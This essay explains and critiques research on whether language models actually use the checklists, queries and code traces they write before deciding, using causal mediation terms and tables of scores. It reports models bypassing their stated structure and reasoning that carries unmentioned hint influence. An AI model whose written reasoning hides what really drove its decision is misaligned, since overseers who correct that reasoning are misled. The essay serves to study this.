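# Whether language models decide by the checklists, rubrics and instructions they are given, or only read them

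## What is the difference between a text a model reads and a structure its decision runs through?

People increasingly use large language models, which are programs that continue text, to decide what grade an exam answer deserves, whether the evidence supports a claim, or which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. They often give the model a rubric or a blank checklist to fill in first, or ask it to reason in steps before it answers. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) studies the variant in which the model must write out an intermediate structure, such as a checklist or a table query, before it decides. Practitioners call this schema-guided reasoning, and much of its appeal is that a person can inspect the structure and overrule parts of it.

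A doctor reviews the checklist behind a model's suggested diagnosis and unticks a symptom the patient does not have. She expects the diagnosis to change if that symptom mattered to it, and a teacher who corrects one rubric item expects the same of the grade. But the model may have based its diagnosis directly on the patient's notes and produced the checklist as a by-product, in which case the correction has little or no effect. The doctor could not have known this beforehand, because the original checklist and diagnosis were consistent with each other.

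### Why the input stays available

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and computes each token from all the text before it, which is called the context. When a model grades a student's essay, the context includes the instructions, the essay, any rubric, and whatever the model has written so far. The essay is still in the context after the model has filled in a checklist, so both the essay and the ticks can affect the grade.

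An exam board could instead have one examiner read the essay and tick the boxes, then pass only the ticked sheet to a clerk, who would set the grade from it alone. A single run of a language model has no separate step that receives only the completed checklist.

Call the input X, the intermediate structure M and the decision Y. The possible routes look like this:

```
X ───→ M ───→ Y
│             ↑
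└─────────────┘
```

M is a mediator if some of the effect of X on Y passes through it. The lower arrow is the direct route from X to Y, and a model that reaches its decision by that route bypasses the structure. Somov and colleagues describe their set-up as a "front-door" structure, a term from causal inference for cases where all of X's influence on Y goes through M. Their models predict Y from both X and M, so whether all the influence goes through M needs to be tested.

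Each token a language model writes can depend on all the tokens before it, but on a particular task the model may behave as though only some of those dependencies existed. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* about free-form reasoning, the ordinary prose that a model writes before its answer. They distinguish four patterns of influence among the instruction, the reasoning and the answer. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. In a common-cause pattern, the instruction drives both, and the reasoning has no influence on the answer. In full connection, the instruction influences both, and the reasoning also influences the answer. In isolation, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer, which must then come directly from the question or from chance.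 Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) add in *Correlation or Causation* that all such models are fully connected to some extent, so their real behaviour is probably a mixture of reasoning towards an answer and explaining one already settled. Whether a model uses its checklist is therefore likely to be a matter of degree.

### Three graders who agree

Suppose a student's essay meets seven of the eight items on a checklist, and three graders each have the essay and the correctly ticked list. The first counts the ticks and ignores the essay. The second ignores the ticks and forms her own view of the essay, which happens to be sound. The third averages those two marks, and all three graders give the essay a 7.

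Now someone unticks items on the list and leaves the essay alone.

| Checklist | Tick counter | Essay reader | Averager |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first filled in (7 ticks) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| One item unticked (6 ticks) | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Four items unticked (3 ticks) | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Before the edit, agreement between the list and the grade doesn't show how any of the graders works. Even a grader who never looks at the list should produce it, because the ticks and her grade both derive from the same essay. Somov and colleagues give the same reason why self-consistency, a match between a model's decision and its own structure, does not establish that the decision relies on the structure. The model can reach the same decision through a shortcut from the input. Bao and colleagues note that this common-cause pattern is hard to detect from a response until the reasoning and the answer visibly contradict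 each other. The better a model is at the task, the more often its checklist and its independent judgement will both be right, and the less their agreement shows about whether it used the checklist.

The size of the edit matters too. If the averager has to report whole marks, she must round 6.5 to 6 or 7, so unticking one item makes her look like either the tick counter or the essay reader. A similar case appears in Somov and colleagues' material. A student had explained why silicon's fifth electron takes so much more energy to remove than its fourth, and Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, ticked seven of eight items and gave a 7. When the researchers unticked one item, the model gave a 6. That is the right response, but an averager who rounds down would have given the same mark. Unticking four items would have distinguished a tick counter from an averager.

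### Direct and indirect effects

The terms for these differences come largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the definitions here follow his paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001. Let x₀ be a weak essay that meets three of the eight items and x₁ the strong one that meets seven. M(x) is the checklist that results from essay x when nobody interferes, and Y(x, m) is the grade for essay x with checklist m attached. E is an average over cases, though with a single pair of essays there is nothing to average. The essay reader would give the weak essay a 3.

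| Effect of replacing x₀ by x₁ | Formula | Tick counter | Essay reader | Averager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | E[Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))] | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Controlled direct, at checklist m | E[Y(x₁, m) − Y(x₀, m)] | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Natural direct | E[Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))] | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Natural indirect | E[Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))] | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The total effect is the change in grade when the strong essay replaces the weak one and the checklist changes with it. The natural direct effect is the change in grade when the strong essay replaces the weak one but the weak essay's checklist stays. The natural indirect effect is the change in grade when the weak essay stays but gets the strong essay's checklist. The controlled direct effect is the difference between the two essays' grades when the experimenter attaches the same checklist, which can be any checklist, to both.

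Pearl's example is a lawsuit over hiring. The court asks whether the employer would have made the same decision had the applicant been of the other sex and everything else unchanged. That is a question about the direct effect of sex on hiring, as distinct from any effect it may have through the applicant's qualifications. The teacher with the checklist is in a similar position because she also cares how the effect comes about. She wants better essays to get better grades through the items on the checklist.

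Full mediation means that once M is fixed, X no longer changes Y. In the notation above, Y(x₁, m) = Y(x₀, m) for every pair of essays and every checklist m, so the controlled direct effect is zero throughout. A natural direct effect of zero is not enough, as an example from Pearl shows. A patient takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. If he is given the drug but kept off aspirin, as he would be without the drug, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. But if his aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, the drug does have an effect.

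Full mediation also does not require correct arithmetic. A grader who looks only at the ticks but adds them up wrong still satisfies the definition. Checking the total requires an aggregation rule, C, which is the fixed function that computes the decision a filled-in structure implies. Here C simply counts ticks.

When a decision is yes or no, claims that a structure carries some fixed fraction of the effect deserve suspicion. For the averager the fraction is half, because averaging is linear and the direct and indirect effects, 2 each, add up to the total of 4. But if a grader passes a student only when the essay reads well and the checklist is also good, the effects don't add up this way. The weak essay with the weak checklist fails and the strong essay with the strong checklist passes, so the total effect is 1. But the strong essay fails with the weak checklist, and the weak essay fails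 with the strong checklist, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero. If either a good essay or a good checklist is enough for a pass, both effects are 1 and they add up to twice the total. Pearl's general relation still holds (the total equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x₁ back to x₀), but it doesn't give a meaningful percentage.

Editing a checklist is simpler than any of these. The experimenter keeps the essay x fixed, changes the checklist from m to m′, and compares Y(x, m′) with Y(x, m). This resembles the natural indirect effect, except that the experimenter chooses m′ instead of taking it from another essay. Pearl points out that natural effects require testing the same patient with and without treatment, which is rarely feasible in medicine. A language model, however, can grade the same essay repeatedly with no memory of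 earlier attempts, and turning off random sampling removes nearly all the noise from the comparison.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied Pearl's effects to language models. They added a hint to the input, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and treated the model's written reasoning as M. They found that reasoning which never mentions the hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer. Reading a structure is therefore a poor way to find out what passes through it, because it can transmit more than it states.

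Another approach is to look inside the network for the route the decision takes. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) replace the model's internal activations at the positions of the reasoning text with activations from a run that had no reasoning. They measure how much this lowers the probability of the reference answer, and compare the drop with the one from doing the same at randomly chosen other positions. If the reasoning positions matter no more than the random ones, the model may have bypassed its reasoning. They warn that it may instead have read the reasoning in an earlier layer and moved the content elsewhere, since attention passes information between positions. Editing the text itself avoids that ambiguity, because the model processes the altered version from the first layer on, and it is also the change a doctor or teacher would actually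 make.

All of this assumes that someone has already decided what M is. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay on interpretability research, argues that this step comes before causal analysis and that no formula can validate it. People have to inspect examples and judge whether the proper unit is a token, a sentence or a reasoning step. The choice is fairly easy for a checklist, because each item is true or false and everybody can see what unticking it means. In free-form reasoning, it is much less clear what would count as changing one step while leaving the others alone.

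### Rubrics and other supplied rules

In the grading example, the ticks depend on the essay. A filled-in structure, such as a checklist, a query or a line-by-line trace of a program's execution, is caused by the input, so it can be a mediator in the strict sense.

A teacher writes a rubric before anyone sits the exam, and its wording stays the same whichever essay comes next. The same is true of instructions and definitions. A supplied rule R therefore has no arrow from the input X, and the diagram is X → Y ← R. Swapping essays leaves the rubric unchanged, so the natural indirect effect of the essay through the rubric is zero by construction, whether or not the model applies the rubric. The sensible question is whether the decision passes through the rule's criteria.

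Suppose one rubric rewards citing sources and another rewards brevity, and each is used to grade the same two essays, a long one with good sources and a short one with none. A grader who applies the criteria will prefer the long essay under the first rubric and the short one under the second. A grader who marks by general impression will rank the essays the same way under both. A sternly worded rubric might still lower all his marks by a point, but it would then have affected the grades only as a text, through its tone. To show that a grader applies the criteria, one has to change a criterion and check that the decisions that depend on it change while the others don't.

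Bao and colleagues treat instructions in nearly the opposite way. They keep the reasoning fixed and paraphrase the instruction, or add a remark that suggests a wrong answer, and they count any effect on the answer against the model. That is fair for those changes because neither should matter, but a changed criterion should. A direct effect of the instructions on the answer can therefore be a defect or what the user asked for, depending on which words changed.

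One document can contain both a text the model reads and a structure its decision runs through. In the silicon example, the eight item descriptions came with the task, and the model added True or False after each. Rewording an item changes the rule, and unticking it changes the filled-in structure. A grade can also depend on the ticks without depending much on the teacher's criteria. This could happen if a model ticked boxes according to its overall impression of the essay and then counted the ticks correctly. Unticking an item would still lower the grade as it should.

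### Counting changed decisions

The average change after an edit is informative for marks out of eight, as long as the edits all push the same way, but it can be badly misleading for pass or fail decisions. Suppose 100 essays come with checklists, 50 of which imply a pass and 50 a fail. An experimenter flips enough items in each checklist to reverse its implication, and the model follows every edit, so 50 passes become fails and 50 fails become passes. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the average is 0.5 both before and after, and the signed average effect is zero even though every decision changed. Counting the changed decisions avoids this problem. It estimates the probability that Y(x, m′) differs from Y(x, m), which here is 100 per cent.

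Accuracy scores have a related weakness: they can hide changes in individual answers. Fu and colleagues corrupt a model's reasoning and record the average change in accuracy, which suits their purpose because they expect corruption to do harm and want to know how much. For GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, accuracy on a set of exam-style logic questions went from 68.8 to 68.3 per cent. That small net change is consistent with the model ignoring the corrupted reasoning, but it could equally occur if answers moved from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong, or from one wrong option to another.

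A raw share of changed decisions has the opposite fault, because it counts every change, including those unrelated to what the edit meant. This is easy to fix where an aggregation rule exists, because C(m′) is the one decision that the edited structure implies. Somov and colleagues choose tasks that have such a rule, and they score the model by comparing its decision with the implied one before and after the edit. By that standard, the averager who drops from 7 to 5 when four items lose their ticks has changed her decision without following the checklist, which implies a 3.

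## What happens when a model's own checklist, query or trace is edited?

Somov and colleagues tested twelve open language models on four tasks to see how often their decisions follow an edited checklist, query or trace. The rate depends heavily on the model and the task. When Llama-3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, followed its own chemistry checklist, it also followed the edited one about nine times out of ten. Qwen3-235B, a still larger model from Alibaba, did the same only about one time in five with traces of a short computer program.

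### How the test works

The model receives an instruction, some worked examples and a case, such as a chemistry question with a student's answer and a blank checklist. It fills in the checklist and gives a grade. The researchers then compare its checklist with a reference version from the dataset. If the model's checklist is right, they make a counterfactual edit, changing it so that it implies a different grade. If it is wrong, they make a correction, replacing it with the reference version.

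They then prompt the model again with the same instruction, question and student's answer, but write the beginning of its reply themselves. This beginning contains the edited checklist and stops at the words "Final grade (0-8):", so the model only has to supply a number. Nothing in the standard prompt suggests that the checklist may have been changed. The researchers compare the new grade with the one that C computes from the edited checklist.

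In the silicon example, where the grade went from 7 to 6, Qwen-3 8B's seven ticks matched the reference list, so the edit was counterfactual. The edit removed the tick for correctly explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy.

Another student answered the same question less well. Qwen-3 8B gave that answer a 6, although the reference checklist has only two of the eight items ticked. When its reply began with the reference checklist, the model gave the answer a 2. The model's own checklist, as printed in the paper, has only four ticks, so the 6 didn't match it even before the edit. Somov and colleagues nevertheless say that the model's checklist supported the 6, and they present the change to 2 as a successful correction.

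The paper scores these two cases differently. Here m and y are the model's own structure and decision, and m′ and y′ are the edited structure and the decision that follows it.

| Score | Share of cases in which | Grade 7 → 6 | Grade 6 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_ID | C(m) = y | counts | does not count |
| F_OOD | C(m′) = y′ | counts | counts |
| F_Strong | both hold | counts | does not count |

ID stands for in-distribution and OOD for out-of-distribution. An edited structure counts as OOD because the model would not have written it itself. F_ID measures self-consistency and F_Strong measures strong faithfulness. F_ID − F_Strong is the share of all cases in which the model agreed with its own structure but did not follow the edited one.

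A model that rarely agrees with its own structure can't have a large gap, because it has little agreement to lose. The follow rate, F_Strong divided by F_ID, accounts for this. It is our own measure, though Somov and colleagues calculate it once in passing, for an average on the chemistry task. On that task, Qwen-3 8B has an F_ID of 0.63, an F_OOD of 0.71 and an F_Strong of 0.52, so its gap is 0.11 and its follow rate is 83 per cent. In another 19 of every 100 cases, as with the second student, the grade disagrees with the checklist before the edit and agrees with it afterwards.

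When only two verdicts are possible, F_OOD alone would overstate how closely a model follows its checklist if the model tends to keep the same verdict after an edit. Suppose a checklist implies that a claim is supported, but the model's verdict is "refuted". If a counterfactual edit makes the checklist imply "refuted" too, the model appears to follow it by repeating its earlier verdict. F_Strong leaves out such cases by requiring the model's verdict to match the checklist both before and after the edit. When the edit reverses the verdict the checklist implies, the model can match it both times only by changing its own verdict.

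### The four tasks

| Benchmark | Input | Structure | Edit | What C computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Chemistry question and student's answer | 6 to 8 true/false items | Flip items | Number of items marked True |
| AVeriTeC | Claim, with questions and explanations | True/false answers to 1 to 7 questions | Flip answers | Supported or Refuted |
| TabFact | Table and a statement about it | Formal query over the table | Swap columns or operators | Result of running the query |
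| CRUXEval | Short Python function and an input | Line-by-line trace of its variables | Change a value | The function's return value |

RiceChem has 1,233 cases and TabFact has 1,252, but AVeriTeC has only 178. Sampling error alone could therefore move an AVeriTeC score near 0.5 by about seven percentage points either way.

For TabFact, the model translates a statement such as "Norway appears more than twice" into a query that selects the rows for Norway, counts them and checks whether the count is greater than 2. Replacing "greater" with "less" will usually reverse the result. For CRUXEval, Somov and colleagues give the example of a function that adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns twice y. With an input of 3, the trace records y = 4 and the answer is 8. If they change the 4 to a 7, a model that follows the trace should answer 14.

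But the model has to look at the code to reach 14, because the trace doesn't contain the instruction to double y. A TabFact query likewise has no result without the table. On these two tasks, C depends on part of the input as well as the structure, even for a model that follows every edit. On RiceChem and AVeriTeC, the list of True and False values is enough for C.

One reason to doubt the paper's "front-door" label is that Pearl's front-door criterion assumes X affects Y only through M. Pearl devised it for situations where a hidden factor affects both X and Y, so that comparing cases with different X gives a misleading estimate of X's effect. If the assumption holds and the hidden factor doesn't affect M directly, a researcher can still work out the effect by estimating the step from X to M and the step from M to Y separately. But Somov and colleagues are testing for a direct path from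 X to Y, and the TabFact and CRUXEval tasks are impossible without one.

The researchers do not need the front-door criterion, because they choose the input and write the edited structure themselves, which leaves no hidden factor to work around. They can change the structure (M) and observe the effect on the decision (Y). The front-door diagram describes what a perfectly mediated decision on RiceChem or AVeriTeC would look like, but the results are equally valid without the front-door label.

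That diagram also fails as a definition of honest reasoning. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that earlier experiments had ruled out answers depending solely on the written reasoning. It also reports an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that such a structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasoning to be faithful. For instance, if a grader fills in a checklist honestly and then rereads the essay to check her total, the essay influences the grade directly, but few people would call her checklist a sham.

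### Results by task and size

The models come from four families: Qwen 3 from Alibaba, Llama 3 from Meta, Falcon 3 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Gemma 2 from Google. Each model's name also gives its size in billions of parameters, the values that training sets. To make the comparison between families fair, Somov and colleagues turned off random sampling and the Qwen models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes out working before it replies.

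The table gives F_ID → F_Strong under the standard prompt for ten of the twelve models, with the follow rate in brackets.

| Model | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44 → 0.17 (39%) | 0.77 → 0.60 (78%) | 0.11 → 0.08 (73%) | 0.26 → 0.13 (50%) |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 → 0.68 (74%) | 0.84 → 0.65 (77%) | 0.29 → 0.21 (72%) | 0.48 → 0.16 (33%) |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 → 0.52 (83%) | 0.72 → 0.31 (43%) | 0.28 → 0.19 (68%) | 0.55 → 0.30 (55%) |
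| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 → 0.70 (84%) | 0.45 → 0.10 (22%) | 0.66 → 0.56 (85%) | 0.74 → 0.15 (20%) |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.28 → 0.05 (18%) | 0.13 → 0.08 (62%) | 0.00 → 0.00 (–) | 0.23 → 0.14 (61%) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.35 → 0.27 (77%) | 0.51 → 0.26 (51%) | 0.20 → 0.17 (85%) | 0.32 → 0.22 (69%) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 → 0.64 (91%) | 0.81 → 0.59 (73%) | 0.47 → 0.35 (74%) | 0.60 → 0.43 (72%) |
| Falcon-3 3B | 0.43 → 0.25 (58%) | 0.85 → 0.75 (88%) | 0.19 → 0.09 (47%) | 0.42 → 0.26 (62%) |
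| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 → 0.55 (72%) | 0.87 → 0.76 (87%) | 0.22 → 0.15 (68%) | 0.46 → 0.29 (63%) |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.58 → 0.22 (38%) | 0.72 → 0.41 (57%) | 0.04 → 0.02 (50%) | 0.30 → 0.18 (60%) |
| Average of the ten | 0.59 → 0.41 (68%) | 0.67 → 0.45 (68%) | 0.25 → 0.18 (74%) | 0.44 → 0.23 (52%) |

The follow rates in the last row are one average divided by the other, so models with more self-consistent cases count for more. Scores for the same model and task sometimes differ by 0.01 between the paper's tables, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are not meaningful.

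Somov and colleagues stress that F_ID exceeds F_Strong throughout. That is nearly guaranteed, because F_Strong adds a second condition to F_ID and can never be higher. The size of the drop is more informative. Their abstract reports failures in "up to 60%" of cases, a figure from the paper's first version, which covered eight models and three benchmarks. The 60% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model never agreed with its own structure. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B has a similar gap of 0.59 of all cases, but this is 80 per cent of the cases that were consistent to begin with.

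In chemistry grading, larger models follow edited checklists better. In the Llama family, the follow rate rises with size from 18 to 77 to 91 per cent. The two Qwen models missing from the table also fit this pattern. The 14B model goes from 0.82 to 0.67 (82 per cent) and the 32B model from 0.85 to 0.75 (88 per cent).

I would not read much into small steps in this ranking, and neither does the pattern need them.

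Each case receives either a correction or a counterfactual edit, and a model that fills in more checklists correctly receives more counterfactual edits. Models tend to follow counterfactual edits more often than corrections, so part of the larger models' advantage may come from receiving an easier mix of edits.

There are also two more substantial reasons why size should help. First, larger models are probably better at counting ticks. With no room for working, the model has to give the total straight after the list, and small models often get it wrong even for a list they have just written. Llama-3.2 3B's grade matches its own ticks in only 28 per cent of cases. Second, larger models can't fall back on much better grading of their own. When Somov and colleagues asked for a grade with no checklist, Llama-3.1 70B got 27 per cent right and Gemma-2 2B got 30 per cent.

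Size doesn't help in the same way on the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC. The two Falcon models follow nearly nine edits in ten, while Qwen-3 14B goes from 0.86 to 0.46 (53 per cent) and Qwen-3 32B from 0.85 to 0.50 (59 per cent). With two possible verdicts, a model that chose at random after the edit would follow about 50 per cent of edits, so Qwen-3 8B, at 43 per cent, kept its verdict slightly more often than chance.

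On this task, the eleven models for which the paper gives a figure averaged 82 per cent correct without a checklist and 61 per cent when they had to fill one in first. On RiceChem, both averages are 27 per cent. A model that can usually judge a claim from the explanations alone has less need to rely on an altered checklist. The drop to 61 per cent also suggests that having to write the checklist somehow makes the verdicts less accurate.

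I put less weight on AVeriTeC than on the other benchmarks, for three reasons.

The prompt tells the model to base its verdict on the filled-in checklist but gives no formula, so the model has to infer one from the worked examples. A verdict that differs from C may therefore come from the model inferring a different rule. Some scores also differ greatly between the paper's two tables. In an eight-model table that appears to date from the first version, Falcon-3 3B falls from 0.82 to 0.37, a follow rate of 45 per cent. The twelve-model table gives 88 per cent. The RiceChem scores in the two tables agree to within 0.01. Qwen3-235B gets only 40 per cent of verdicts right on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than guessing. This may be because many of its replies didn't contain a verdict in the form the researchers' pattern matching looked for.

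**Table queries.** The gaps on TabFact are small, but that does not show that the models follow their queries. Gemma-2 2B has a gap of 0.02, compared with 0.36 on RiceChem, but its TabFact answer agreed with its own query in only 4 per cent of cases, and half of that agreement disappeared after the edit. Follow rates on TabFact are fairly high, averaging 74 per cent, but for the smaller models they cover only a small and unusual minority of cases.

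F_ID is low here because self-consistency is harder when the model must write a valid query and then work out its result from the table without executing it. Llama-3.2 3B scores zero on everything, including accuracy, which looks more like a failure to produce readable output than bad reasoning. Somov and colleagues suggest that harder tasks may force models to rely more on the structure. That is possible, but the low starting F_ID is enough to explain the small gaps.

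TabFact queries must also end in "=True" or "=False", and a model could copy that ending as its answer without running the query. Swapping a column would then leave its answer unchanged. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports a related problem in tests that corrupt written-out reasoning. When the reasoning ends with an explicit answer line, as in two popular sets of maths problems, the tests largely measure where the answer appears. The checklists in RiceChem and AVeriTeC contain no such line, so a model can't get the right decision by copying one.

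**Code traces.** On CRUXEval, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, does worst. Its answer agrees with its own trace in 74 per cent of cases, but its strong faithfulness is only 0.15. Somov and colleagues report that Qwen-3 14B and 32B also follow edits less often than much smaller Llama and Falcon models. They argue that a model that is good at code works out the answer from the function and skips the trace. They note in support that the Qwen models recover when an external program computes the answer from the trace.

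The explanation is plausible, but the trend holds in the Qwen family and not in the Llama family, where the follow rate rises with size from 61 to 69 to 72 per cent. Skill at running code may matter more than size. Llama-3.1 70B gets 48 per cent of the answers right, about the same as Qwen-3 8B, while Qwen3-235B gets 71 per cent. Qwen-3 4B fits less well, as it gets only 41 per cent right and still follows only a third of the edits. On this account, a larger model gains little ability to grade chemistry answers without a checklist, but it may gain a lot of ability to run a function without a trace.

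An edited trace is also easier to recognise as wrong than an edited checklist. If the code sets y to x + 1 and x is 3, anyone can check from the code that a trace with y = 7 is mistaken. Whether a student "correctly explains" something is a matter of judgement, so a model has less reason to reject somebody else's answer. A user who wants to know what the function returns would presumably prefer 8 to 14, so a model that bypasses its trace to answer 8 has not necessarily done anything the user would object to.

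### Why are corrections harder?

Somov and colleagues compared models on each task, leaving out those with fewer than ten cases of either kind, and found that models follow counterfactual edits more often than corrections. The difference is clearest on RiceChem. On AVeriTeC, several models respond about equally to both, and on TabFact the models vary widely, with some following corrections at least as well. The Falcon models follow counterfactual edits more often on all three benchmarks, while the Llama models follow counterfactual edits more often on some benchmarks and corrections more often on others.

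This result is awkward for anyone who wants to supervise a model by editing its checklist. The doctor and the teacher will mostly be correcting mistakes, so a model that readily accepts new mistakes is of little use to them.

The paper describes the asymmetry as models being easier to disrupt than to correct, but it doesn't isolate a cause. One possible explanation is that the two kinds of edit apply to different cases. A model receives a counterfactual edit only when it has filled in the structure correctly, so these tend to be cases it understands. Corrections go to the cases it got wrong, where the student's answer may be ambiguous or the table hard to read. Whatever confused the model the first time is still in the context when it decides again.

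The two groups may also differ in self-consistency. A model that fills in a checklist wrongly may be more likely to give a total that doesn't match it, as Qwen-3 8B did when it ticked four items and gave a 6. If the plotted scores require the checklist and total to agree before the edit, as F_Strong does, such cases lower the scores for corrections even when the model follows the corrected list perfectly.

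The edits can also differ in size. The silicon example required a drop of one point, while the other student's correction required a drop of four. A model that behaves like the averaging grader may make the full one-point drop but not the full four-point drop. Some corrections may require no change in score, because a checklist with one tick too many and one too few has the right total. A fairer comparison would use the same students and edits of the same size, first introducing errors into a correct checklist and then correcting a wrong one.

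### Newer models, closed models and reasoning mode

The protocol requires control over how the model's reply begins, which Somov and colleagues note is not possible with most closed models. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment on the leading commercial systems. The closest evidence comes from tests that edit ordinary written reasoning.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave thirteen models the first few steps of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a version of Qwen3-235B. In one version of the test, they added a false calculation to the steps. For example, a player joins nine groups with four other people in each, and the partial solution says that 9 × 4 = 15. Each model attempted 100 such problems. Small models lost 50 to 60 per cent of their accuracy, while larger models lost much less.

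Aravindan and Kejriwal count it as a success when a model overcomes the planted error, whereas on CRUXEval the same behaviour counts as a failure to follow the trace. The two findings are compatible, because in the maths test, and among the Qwen models on CRUXEval, larger models were more likely than small ones to disregard a false intermediate value when they could work out the right one from the question. But the models in the maths test could write further steps and correct the error as they went, while those on CRUXEval had to answer at once.

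*Project Ariadne* (2026) ran a similar test on an agent based on GPT-4o, an older closed model from OpenAI. It reversed the agent's first reasoning step on 500 questions and used another model to judge whether the final answer had changed. Most answers stayed much the same. On science questions, 96 per cent of answers survived even though the edited reasoning contradicted them, while answers to maths questions changed more often. This fits the idea that models keep answers they can reach by another route. However, reversing a sentence of prose doesn't imply one particular new answer in the way that unticking a box does.

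It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from switching reasoning mode off. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge between two responses they could not see. The models saw only which response was better on each of five criteria and a strict rule for choosing the winner. A response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on something, the judge must declare the result undetermined, even if one is better on most criteria.

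With reasoning off, six open models got every clear case right but named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicts, where the rule forbids naming one. Qwen3-8B did so in 26 per cent. The responses were not in the context, so the models could not have relied on them instead of the verdicts. They failed to apply the rule to the verdicts they were given. With reasoning on and a larger token allowance, Qwen3-8B and two other models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements on a separate set that covered every possible combination of verdicts.

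Some of the failures on RiceChem might disappear in the same way if the models had space to count. The effect on CRUXEval is harder to predict, since a model could use the space to follow the edited trace carefully, or to run the function again and discover that the trace is wrong.

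## Why do models fail to follow an edited structure?

The short CRUXEval function discussed earlier returns twice y. If someone changes y = 4 to y = 7 in the model's trace, the model could give an answer other than 14 for three reasons.

A model may fail to follow an edited trace for one of three reasons. The first is computation failure, where the model can't get from the trace to the answer. Doubling 7 is easy, but a small model may well fail when it has to total eight ticks or run a table query without writing anything down. The second is bypass, where the model works out its answer from the function and the input, so the altered line makes little difference. The third is rejection, where the model processes the altered line, treats it as a mistake because it conflicts with the code, and answers from the code.

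| | Computation failure | Bypass | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after y = 4 becomes y = 7 | Any wrong number | 8 | 8 |
| Most likely when | The decision is hard to compute from the structure | The input is easy to decide without the structure | The edit plainly contradicts the input |
| Does a more glaring edit get ignored more often? | No | No | Yes |
| What should help | Room to calculate, or a calculator | Hiding the input | Telling the model that the edit is deliberate |

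A model that answers 12 has followed neither the trace nor the code, so many computation failures could be identified from the wrong answers alone. Bypass and rejection couldn't be told apart this way, because both lead to 8. Somov and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the models gave. That information would hardly help on AVeriTeC and TabFact, where there are only two possible verdicts and every failure to follow a reversed structure produces the old one.

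The models' scores help narrow down the cause. On CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B's answers mostly agree with its own traces, but with only 17 per cent of the edited ones. The edit changes one value, and finishing a function from y = 7 is rarely harder than finishing it from y = 4, so if the model could do the calculation before the edit, it could do it afterwards. If it couldn't, the earlier agreement must have come from running the function directly, which is also bypass. On RiceChem, by contrast, Llama-3.2 3B's grade seldom matches even its own unedited ticks. Rejecting an edit can't explain that mismatch, so poor counting is the most likely cause.

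Rejection also doesn't easily explain why models follow corrections less often than counterfactual edits. A corrected checklist agrees with the student's answer, so a model that rejects edits for contradicting the evidence should accept corrections and resist counterfactual edits. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of edit apply to different cases, but rejection is very unlikely to be the main cause on RiceChem, where the difference is clearest.

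### Handing the calculation to a program

Somov and colleagues tried to remove computation failures by giving eight models a program that computes C. On RiceChem, the model fills in the checklist as before, then writes a call to the program, passing it the ticks as a list of True and False values. The prompt forbids the model to compute the grade itself. On TabFact the model passes its query word for word, and on CRUXEval the whole trace. The program's output is the decision. In the edited runs, the researchers supply the start of the reply, which now ends at the words "Final tool call:".

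In most combinations of model and task, the gap between F_ID and F_Strong shrinks to less than 0.03. The exceptions are Gemma-2 2B and Falcon-3 3B on RiceChem, with gaps of 0.26 and 0.18, and the smallest Llama model on CRUXEval. It is uncertain how far the gaps fell on AVeriTeC, because the original gaps for Qwen-3 8B and Qwen-3 1.7B are 0.63 and 0.62 in the discussion of the tool results but 0.41 and 0.17 in the main results table.

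Somov and colleagues call the gap "largely computational" in their conclusion, but they attribute the CRUXEval gap to capable models skipping the trace, which they call "active bypass". They support these opposite diagnoses with the same kind of evidence, that the gap closes when the model uses the program.

The result shows that the models can copy an edited structure, but it is compatible with all three explanations for why they didn't follow it before. This is because the program changes two things at once. The model no longer has to calculate anything, and it can no longer answer from the input. It only has to copy text from a few lines above. A model that had been rejecting the edits could also do this, since it can copy a list without accepting it as true.

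The gaps that remain may be more informative than those that closed. Somov and colleagues attribute them to small models' difficulty in producing a correct call. But formatting errors should also affect calls made before the edit, which would lower F_ID without creating much of a gap. Gemma-2 2B's gap of 0.26 means that in about a quarter of all cases, it passed a list with the right total for its own checklist and then a list with the wrong total for the edited one. It may have been regrading the student's answer as it wrote the list. If so, a model can bypass a structure even when it is supposed to be copying it. Falcon-3 3B's gap was 0.18 both with and without the program.

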